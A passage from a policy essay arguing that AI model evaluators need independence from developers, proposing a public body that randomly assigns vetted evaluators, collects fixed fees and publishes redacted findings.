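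The voluntary evaluators at AI companies have much less security. A developer can end the contract, limit their access or prevent them from publishing. METR's Hugging Face investigation also depended on OpenAI's technology, though METR's critics have concentrated on its alleged donors. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Senator Jerry McNerney's office, reports that the investigators used free computing credits and a model from the same family that took part in the attack. Outsiders could hardly read tens of thousands of agents' messages without an AI model's help. A public fund could pay for the computing power, and investigators could check part of the work with another company's model.

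Congress could copy the Gujarat system with few changes. A public body would keep a list of qualified evaluators. For each developer, it would exclude evaluators who do other business with that developer and pick one of the rest at random. It would collect a fixed fee from the developer and have a second evaluator repeat some of the work. Only the public body could dismiss an evaluator. The regulator would get the full findings, and the public would get a version without trade secrets or details that could help an attacker.

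Developers could fairly object to opening their most sensitive systems to people they had not chosen, since every extra person with access is another security risk. A poor evaluator could also delay a model for no good reason. Security clearances and a quick appeal to the public body would reduce these problems. A shortage of qualified evaluators is harder to solve. Choosing at random gives little protection if only two organizations can do the work and one has a conflict of interest. Until there are more qualified evaluators, the public body could assign them itself and publish its reasons, which would still be safer than letting the developer choose.
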